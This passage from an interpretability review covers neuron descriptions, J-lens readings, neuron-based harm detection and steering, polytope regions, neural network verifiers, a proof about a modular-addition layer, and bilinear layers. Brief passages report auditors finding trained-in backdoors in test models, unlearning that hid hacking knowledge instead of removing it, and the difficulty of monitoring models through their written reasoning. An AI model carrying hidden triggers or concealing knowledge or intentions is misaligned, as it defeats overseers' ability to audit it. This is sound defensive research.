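In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used. A description that works on ordinary documents may fail on unusual ones, and safety researchers often care most about unusual situations. The post suggests testing on gibberish, on prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards, and on new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behavior better than reading the prompt does. Average accuracy across a large body of text does not show whether the descriptions meet this standard.

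Another objection is that these methods might produce convincing results even where there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a study in which standard brain-scan analysis appeared to find social emotions in a dead fish. Méloux and colleagues note that several interpretability methods, including causal ones, can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A causal test shows that a component has an effect but not, by itself, that the proposed explanation is the best one. They recommend comparing each explanation with specific alternatives. Tigges and colleagues used one such alternative, random directions in the same model, as a baseline when they analyzed modes.

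### What a neuron writes

Descriptions based on activating text cover only what activates a neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows program, examines what the neuron adds to the residual stream.

They read these additions with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian describes how small changes at one layer affect the model's later states. The lens averages Jacobians over many positions in many texts to get one linear map per layer. Applying this map to a neuron's output weights gives the words the neuron tends to make more likely.

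Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that very noisy gradients at some positions corrupt this average, and they offer an improved version that mostly discards them. A single linear map also cannot capture an effect that later layers reverse in certain contexts.

One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows why a neuron's description should include its effect on the output. The neuron makes the token "John" more likely in a prompt about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel (John the Evangelist). Judged by its inputs alone, it seems polysemantic, and an automated description based on activating text did not mention John.

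To interpret this neuron correctly, researchers need to know both its gate value and the sign of its activation. When the gate is open, the activation is always negative, so the neuron subtracts its output weights, w. It therefore promotes "John" by adding −w, and anyone who looked up the words promoted by w would be reading the wrong direction. Its activation is positive only when the gate value is negative and SiLU passes a small signal with the opposite sign.

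Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They measured what a neuron adds, whereas Cammarata measured the range of inputs that activate it. The result still depends on what counts as one concept. The "John" neuron promotes one token, but the program and the evangelist have little in common besides that name, so the neuron has one function if we count tokens and at least two if we count the people or things they name.

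They also tested their readings causally by switching neurons off and by moving a neuron's output to a different layer. The output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, although earlier studies had suggested that a vector's meaning might depend on the neuron's layer.

### Detection and steering

If these readings are accurate, neurons should also be useful as tools. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons by their strongest activating passages, their automated descriptions and their J-lens readings. They used a Claude agent to make the selection in some tests and a simple similarity search in others.

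The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. This evidence is correlational, since a neuron can activate on harmful text without affecting the model's response to it. Steering, which uses the neurons' output vectors to push a model toward or away from a behavior, tests for a causal effect. It worked about as well as methods that need training. The neurons therefore have an advantage when no labeled examples are available.

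The researchers also compared neurons before and after finetuning (further training for a specific purpose). Examining neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviors that developers had trained into test models, such as a backdoor that a particular trigger sets off. Another test used models that had supposedly unlearned dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining neurons helped show how. This resembles the difference between an unused signal and a destroyed one, although here the cause was training, not the activation function.

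### Do readable neurons explain a whole model?

Accurate descriptions of individual neurons would still leave out how the neurons combine. One neuron may make "Austin" more likely, but the answer also depends on every other neuron that raises or lowers the score for "Austin", and on the attention layers that move information about "Dallas" to the right position.

Arora and colleagues tried to map some of these connections. Starting from the 1,000 neurons with the highest attribution on the agreement task, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach faithfulness above 80%. They concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they propose grouping neurons and describing the groups automatically.

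The same problem arises with facts. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Because these neurons generally represented related concepts, Shone and Dunlap describe facts as distributed but still readable. Their result shows that the concepts are recognizable, but it doesn't explain how the neurons produce the answer.

The broadest criticism comes from Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which studies mathematical approaches to AI safety. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models and that Cammarata's essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Hilton's figure and the 90% estimate can both be roughly right, because his covers the workings of a whole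 model, while the 90% estimate covers only the main job of a single pole. It is still unclear how much of a whole model can be explained by describing the main jobs of its poles.

Lewis Smith's essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* similarly questions whether a large enough catalog of readable features would completely describe a model. Unlike a catalog of autoencoder latents, a catalog of neurons leaves no reconstruction error. The neurons' exact activations, together with the weights and the attention layers, account for everything the model computes. Replacing those activations with short descriptions loses some of that information, and even the best simulations in Goodfire's tests were imperfect.

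Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's team had shifted away from its long-standing focus on fully understanding models by decomposing them into interpretable parts. The team now prioritizes work that can help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting harmful intentions that a model does not put into words. Lindsey's reasons include recent cases of misbehavior and the growing difficulty of monitoring models through their written reasoning. These reasons support seeking faster results, but they do not settle whether neurons are the right unit.

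## Can a description of a nonlinear layer be proved correct?

Experiments on a neuron can cover only the inputs that researchers try, while a proof can cover every input in a stated range. For ReLU networks, an exact description is available to start from, because the network is linear for all inputs that share an on/off pattern. In the worked example from the first section, neuron A computes 2x₁ − 0.5x₂, neuron B computes x₁ − x₂, and the output is 3A + 4B after ReLU. Four formulas describe this network completely:

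| Neurons that are on | Output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Only A | 6x₁ − 1.5x₂ |
| Only B | 4x₁ − 4x₂ |
| Both | 10x₁ − 5.5x₂ |

Each formula applies in one region of the plane, and neighboring formulas agree at the border. For example, B switches on where x₁ = x₂, where the formulas for "only A" and "both" give the same output, 4.5x₁. A realistic network has far too many regions to list this way.

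### Counting the regions

With two inputs, each neuron in the first layer switches on or off along a straight line. A new line can cross each earlier line only once, so the tenth line adds at most ten regions. Ten neurons therefore create at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 56 regions, although ten switches have 1,024 combinations. The other combinations never occur. For one layer of n neurons with d inputs, *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) gives the maximum as

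C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j neurons out of n. This is always less than 2ⁿ when there are fewer inputs than neurons, but it still grows quickly as inputs are added. For 512 neurons with 128 inputs, the maximum is more than 10¹²³.

In deeper networks, the borders from later layers bend wherever they cross an earlier border. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes how researchers find lower limits on the maximum number of regions by constructing networks with many regions, and upper limits from the geometry of the borders. Typical networks can have far fewer regions than the maximum. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) notes Hanin and Rolnick's result that the average number of regions along a straight line through the input space grows only in proportion to the number of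 neurons.

### Regions as units of meaning

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, proposed interpreting networks by their regions instead of by neurons or directions, partly because a direction can have different effects at different strengths. In a purely linear network without biases, doubling a layer's activations doubles the final scores and leaves the top class the same. But in the image network InceptionV1, scaling up the activations for a picture of a cougar changed the predicted class to cheetah.

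Within one region, a direction always has the same effect. Its effect is usually similar in neighboring regions, because their on/off patterns differ by a single neuron. In the table above, going from "only A" to "both" adds B's contribution, 4x₁ − 4x₂. Black and colleagues suggested that a feature might correspond to a group of neighboring regions, and tested three predictions.

The first was that such groups would have a single meaning even where directions had several. When they sorted tokens by on/off pattern alone, many groups had a recognizable theme, such as words for groups of patients in medical trials. But a standard method for finding directions also found directions that mostly had a single meaning, so this result doesn't favor regions over directions. The language model was GPT-2 Small, which uses GELU, so its on/off patterns only approximate those in the theory.

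They also predicted more borders per unit of distance between images of different classes than between images of the same class. This was true in a trained network, but the difference was small. It grew in later layers and did not appear in an untrained network. Finally, they predicted that scaling up an activation vector would change the network's classification where the vector crossed many borders. Instead, most borders were closer to zero than the original vector, and the classification often changed farther out, where there were few borders.

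The main limitation is that regions do not divide a network's knowledge into reusable parts. A group of regions for "red car at night" would not separate the color from the object or the lighting. Black and colleagues said they were unsure whether the gains were worth the added complexity. In transformers, normalization also rescales the residual stream by an amount that depends on every feature present, which could make it hard for a model to keep one feature within a particular region.

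### Bounding a ReLU whose sign is uncertain

Verifiers are programs that prove properties of networks without listing every region. A typical property is that changing each pixel by up to 1% cannot change an image's label. The verifier starts with the allowed range for each pixel and calculates a range for each pre-activation. If the range is entirely positive or entirely negative, the neuron's on/off state is certain. Neurons whose ranges include both signs are the difficult ones.

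Suppose a pre-activation z lies between −1 and 3. The verifier encloses the ReLU curve between two straight lines, because lines are easy to propagate through the next layer. The upper line, 3(z + 1)/4, joins the curve's endpoints. At z = 0 it allows an activation of 0.75, although the true activation is 0. The lower line can be αz for any slope α between 0 and 1.

These errors add up. If a neuron in the next layer sums 100 such activations, its upper bound may be as much as 75 too high. Its computed range may then include both signs when its true range does not, which introduces another error.

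Errors also arise when a verifier loses track of how neurons are related. Suppose two neurons have the same pre-activation z, again between −1 and 3, and the next layer subtracts one activation from the other. The true difference is always 0, but some methods allow much more:

| Method | Largest difference it allows |
|---|---|
| A separate range of 0 to 3 for each activation | 3 |
| Two lines, with α = 0 | 3 |
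| Two lines, with α = 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Separate proofs for z below 0 and z at or above 0 | 0 |

Good verifiers therefore adjust the slopes to get the tightest bound, then split each neuron that is still uncertain into two cases. Splitting is exact, but 50 uncertain neurons have more than 10¹⁵ combinations of cases. Branch and bound avoids checking most of them by dropping a whole group of combinations once the bounds for that group prove the property.

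Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the current tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bounds of this kind with branch and bound and also handles sigmoid, tanh and transformers. The competition's networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, with an image classifier the largest. One pair of vision transformers had fewer than 80,000 parameters each, and a sentence classifier had about 4,000. Size is only a rough guide to difficulty, because a narrow range of inputs leaves few neurons uncertain even in a large network. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, so their proofs can fail for inputs extremely close to a decision boundary when the network runs with rounded numbers.

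Verifiers can certify properties of a network's outputs, such as "the score for 'dog' stays highest", which a researcher can write as a set of inequalities. They cannot certify that "this neuron detects dogs", because no formula defines which images show a dog, and so no known inequality expresses the claim. A successful proof may also consist of thousands of separate cases and give no insight into how the network works.

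### A layer that computes an integral

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, used a proof to test an explanation of how a nonlinear layer works. They studied a small transformer that adds two numbers from 0 to 58 and gives the remainder after division by 59. It has one MLP layer with 512 ReLU neurons. Its attention weights are fixed at ½, so attention averages the model's representations of the two numbers. They trained the model on 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs, and it learned to answer all of them correctly.

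Earlier studies had shown that models of this kind place numbers on circles. With a frequency of 12, for example, each number is 12/59 of a turn past the one before it. The main model used four frequencies: 12, 18, 21 and 22. Let k be the angle between consecutive numbers, so that a and b have the angles ka and kb. Averaging their points gives a point at half the combined angle, k(a + b)/2. If the angles are 20° and 60°, the average is at 40°, but the correct answer is at 80°. The MLP layer must therefore double the angle. Earlier researchers had run every possible input through the layer and confirmed that it does this, but their check did not explain how.

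Yip and colleagues found that each neuron works mainly with one frequency, k. Its pre-activation is roughly proportional to cos(s + φ), where s is the halved angle and φ is the neuron's input phase, a fixed angle set by its weights. The neuron's effect on the score for a possible answer c is proportional to cos(kc + ψ), where ψ is its output phase, also a fixed angle. The output phase was almost exactly double the input phase, and the phases were spread fairly evenly around the circle.

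These patterns matter because of a mathematical identity:

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs once around the circle. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. One way to estimate an integral is to fill the area under the curve with narrow rectangles. In this layer, each neuron supplies one rectangle, with its phase setting the position and its weights setting the width. With a + b and c both equal to 0, the exact integral is 0.667. Eight evenly spaced neurons would give 0.785, and sixteen would give 0.693. The main model has more than a hundred neurons for some frequencies.

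The identity depends on the activation function. ReLU(z) equals z/2 + |z|/2, and the z/2 part integrates to zero, so the whole result comes from |z|/2. Without ReLU, the same neurons would produce no double-angle signal from their main frequency.

### How much did the proof establish?

Yip and colleagues compared the layer's sum with the exact integral, using only the |z|/2 part of ReLU. They measured the actual error by trying every input, then calculated an upper bound on the error from the weights alone. The curve's slope is never more than 2, so at a distance d from a neuron's phase, the curve differs from the height of that neuron's rectangle by at most 2d. Adding up these differences, plus an allowance for output phases that are not exactly doubled, gives the bound, which holds for every a, b and c. The errors below are percentages of the integral's average size.

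| Frequency | Actual error | Proved upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | 70% |
| 18 | 3% | 49% |
| 21 | 5% | 54% |
| 22 | 3% | 48% |

A bound below 100% is informative, because an explanation that predicted zero would have an error of 100%. But these bounds are about ten or more times the actual errors. They assume that all the rectangles' errors point in the same direction, when a surplus in one place partly cancels a shortage next to it. The researchers did not know how to calculate this cancellation efficiently.

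The proof also does not show that the whole model adds correctly. It leaves out the biases, the path around the MLP layer and the neurons' weaker frequencies. A complete proof would have to bound the effects of all three.

To see whether other models used the same method, Yip and colleagues trained 151 models in total, each with a different random seed. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output. The phases followed the doubling pattern closely at every main frequency in 78 of those 100, and they were roughly evenly spaced in 54. When each frequency of the 100 models was counted separately, the actual errors were below 10% in 82% of cases. The median proved bound in those cases was 47% of the integral's size. Numerical integration seems to be common in these models, but not universal.

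### The frequencies that the first explanation missed

The integral explanation has a weakness when a and b are on opposite sides of a circle. Their average is then close to the center, so the signal for the correct answer almost vanishes. According to this explanation, the score for c should be proportional to

|cos(k(a − b)/2)| · cos(k(a + b − c)),

where the first factor is the length of the averaged point. This formula explained 86% of the variance in the model's scores, which might have seemed good enough. But leaving out the first factor raised the figure to 98%, so something was compensating for the weak signal.

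The cause was a second frequency in each neuron, usually twice its main one. It adds a term proportional to −cos(k(a − b)) · cos(k(a + b − c)) through the linear half of ReLU. When a and b are opposite each other, cos(k(a − b)) is −1, so the term supports the correct answer where the main signal fails. When a equals b, the term works against the correct answer, but the main signal is then at its strongest. The original formula explained 99% of the variance when Yip and colleagues looked only at the |z|/2 half of ReLU, so their first explanation was right about that half but missed the linear half's contribution.

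### Why does a cheaper proof suggest better understanding?

Anyone can check a description of a small layer by running the layer on every input, even without understanding how it works. For this model, that takes roughly 3,481 × 512 × 128, or 228 million, steps. Yip and colleagues aimed for a proof that can be checked by reading the layer's weights once and spending one step on each input, which takes roughly 512 × 128 + 3,481, or 69,000, steps. Both counts ignore constant factors.

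A proof can skip most of the calculation only if it relies on some regularity in the weights. Here, the regularity is that the phases double and spread around the circle. If this explanation had been wrong, the shortened calculation would have given a bound too loose to be useful. Yip and colleagues therefore use how much calculation a proof needs as a measure of understanding, following earlier work by Gross and colleagues. The looseness of a bound also shows how much of the layer's accuracy the explanation does not yet account for.

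The measure is limited because a short proof could rest on a regularity that people find meaningless, and a correct explanation might be hard to turn into a short proof. The method also took a great deal of manual work, even though the mathematics of the task was already well understood. Yip and colleagues say it will need automated tools to be practical.

### Choosing a layer that is easier to analyze

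Designers can also replace the activation function with one that permits exact analysis. A bilinear layer is a gated layer with no activation function on its gate, so each neuron just multiplies two weighted sums:

(w_gate·x)(w_up·x) = xᵀ(w_gate w_upᵀ)x.

This is a quadratic form, meaning a sum of products of pairs of inputs, with a coefficient for each pair. To analyze an output such as the score for the digit 5, researchers add up the neurons' matrices according to how much each neuron contributes to that score. The resulting matrix Q can always be made symmetric without changing the output, which can then be written as

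xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢ·x)².

The vectors vᵢ are the eigenvectors of Q. They are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, and each eigenvalue λᵢ gives the importance of vᵢ.

The simplest example is a neuron that computes x₁x₂. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalues of ½ and −½, so x₁x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)²/4 − (x₁ − x₂)²/4.

| Input | First eigenvector's term | Second eigenvector's term | Output |
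|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 6.25 | −0.25 | 6 |
| (3, 0) | 2.25 | −2.25 | 0 |
| (3, −2) | 0.25 | −6.25 | −6 |

When only x₁ is present, the two terms cancel, so the neuron responds only to the combination.

This form also lets researchers bound the error without test data. If they keep only the most important eigenvectors, the error for any input x is at most the size of the largest omitted eigenvalue times the squared length of x. For example, if that eigenvalue is 0.05 and the input has length 2, the error is at most 0.2. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* that bounds based on the omitted weights could offer better safety guarantees.

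### What the eigenvectors showed

Pearce and colleagues trained small bilinear networks on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing. Each class had only a few large eigenvalues. For the digit 5, the two most important positive eigenvectors detected the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two detected the bottom of the digit. For trousers, an important eigenvector detected the gap between the legs. In a related paper, *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) kept only ten eigenvectors per digit and lost less than 1% of the accuracy.

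The eigenvectors also showed that networks trained without added noise relied on pixels near the edge of the image, where digits rarely appear. Without running the network, Pearce and colleagues used this to design an edge pattern that made it misclassify digits. The misclassifications are causal evidence that the eigenvectors describe what the network uses.

In language models, the researchers used sparse autoencoders to choose which outputs to analyze. In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, one latent depends on the combination of the current word and its context, much like x₁x₂. When the current word is one like "not" and the context suggests a word like "bad", the latent makes positive words like "good" more likely. Two eigenvectors predicted its activation with a correlation of 0.76 when it was active. The researchers picked this example by hand, but in three language models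 with up to 335 million parameters, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most latents when they were active.

These correlations are far too low for a complete description, and they depend on the autoencoder. Training an autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59 but barely changed its reconstruction error. The eigenvectors are computed directly from the weights, but choosing which output to analyze still depends on data.

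An eigenvector can also have more than one meaning. Squaring removes the sign, so the positive part of an eigenvector can respond to a digit 1 that slants left while its negative part responds to one that slants right. Depth is a bigger obstacle, because the number of eigenvectors multiplies with each layer. In a model with 300 dimensions, an output can have 300 eigenvectors in the last layer, and each of these needs up to 300 of its own in the layer before, for a total of up to 90,000 after two layers and 27 million after three, even without attention.

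### What does the simpler layer cost?

Bilinear layers performed almost as well as SwiGLU in Shazeer's tests, and Pearce and colleagues measured the difference in language models with about 30 million parameters. With the same amount of training data, the loss was 1.337 for bilinear layers and 1.321 for SwiGLU, which needed 6% less training to match the bilinear model. Bilinear layers run faster, so with the same training time the losses were almost equal, at 1.337 and 1.336.

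An existing model can also be converted to use linear gates. Pearce and colleagues did this to TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, by gradually straightening its SiLU curve. After 400 million tokens of further training, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy given the same training with SiLU, and the gap was still shrinking.

Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, tried to reduce the cost by putting a mild nonlinearity back on the gate. With their settings, the function, called SQS, is

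(z − 0.01 · sign(z)) / (1 + 0.5|z|).

The function is nearly linear for small gate values and levels off toward 2 or −2 for large ones. The table compares gated networks with different functions on the gate.

| Function on the gate | Digits, loss | Clothing, loss | Clothing, accuracy | Children's stories, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (bilinear) | 0.1431 | 0.5672 | 84.6% | 1.9065 |
| ReLU | 0.1305 | 0.5322 | 84.2% | 1.9021 |
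| GELU | 0.0680 | 0.3599 | 86.8% | 1.9061 |
| SiLU (SwiGLU) | 0.0728 | 0.3605 | 86.8% | 1.9042 |
| SQS | 0.0834 | 0.3890 | 86.2% | 1.9020 |

On images, SQS closed about 85% of the gap in loss between the bilinear network and SwiGLU. On stories, all five results were within 0.005 of one another, too close to rank with confidence. The language models were also small, with four layers and 128 dimensions.

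The most important eigenvectors of the SQS networks closely matched those of bilinear networks, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95. However, a layer with SQS is not a quadratic form, so its eigenvectors do not give its exact output. At a gate value of 10, a bilinear neuron multiplies the up value by 10, while an SQS neuron multiplies it by 1.67. The eigenvectors may still show which features the network responds to, but a proof would again have to bound the effect of the activation function.
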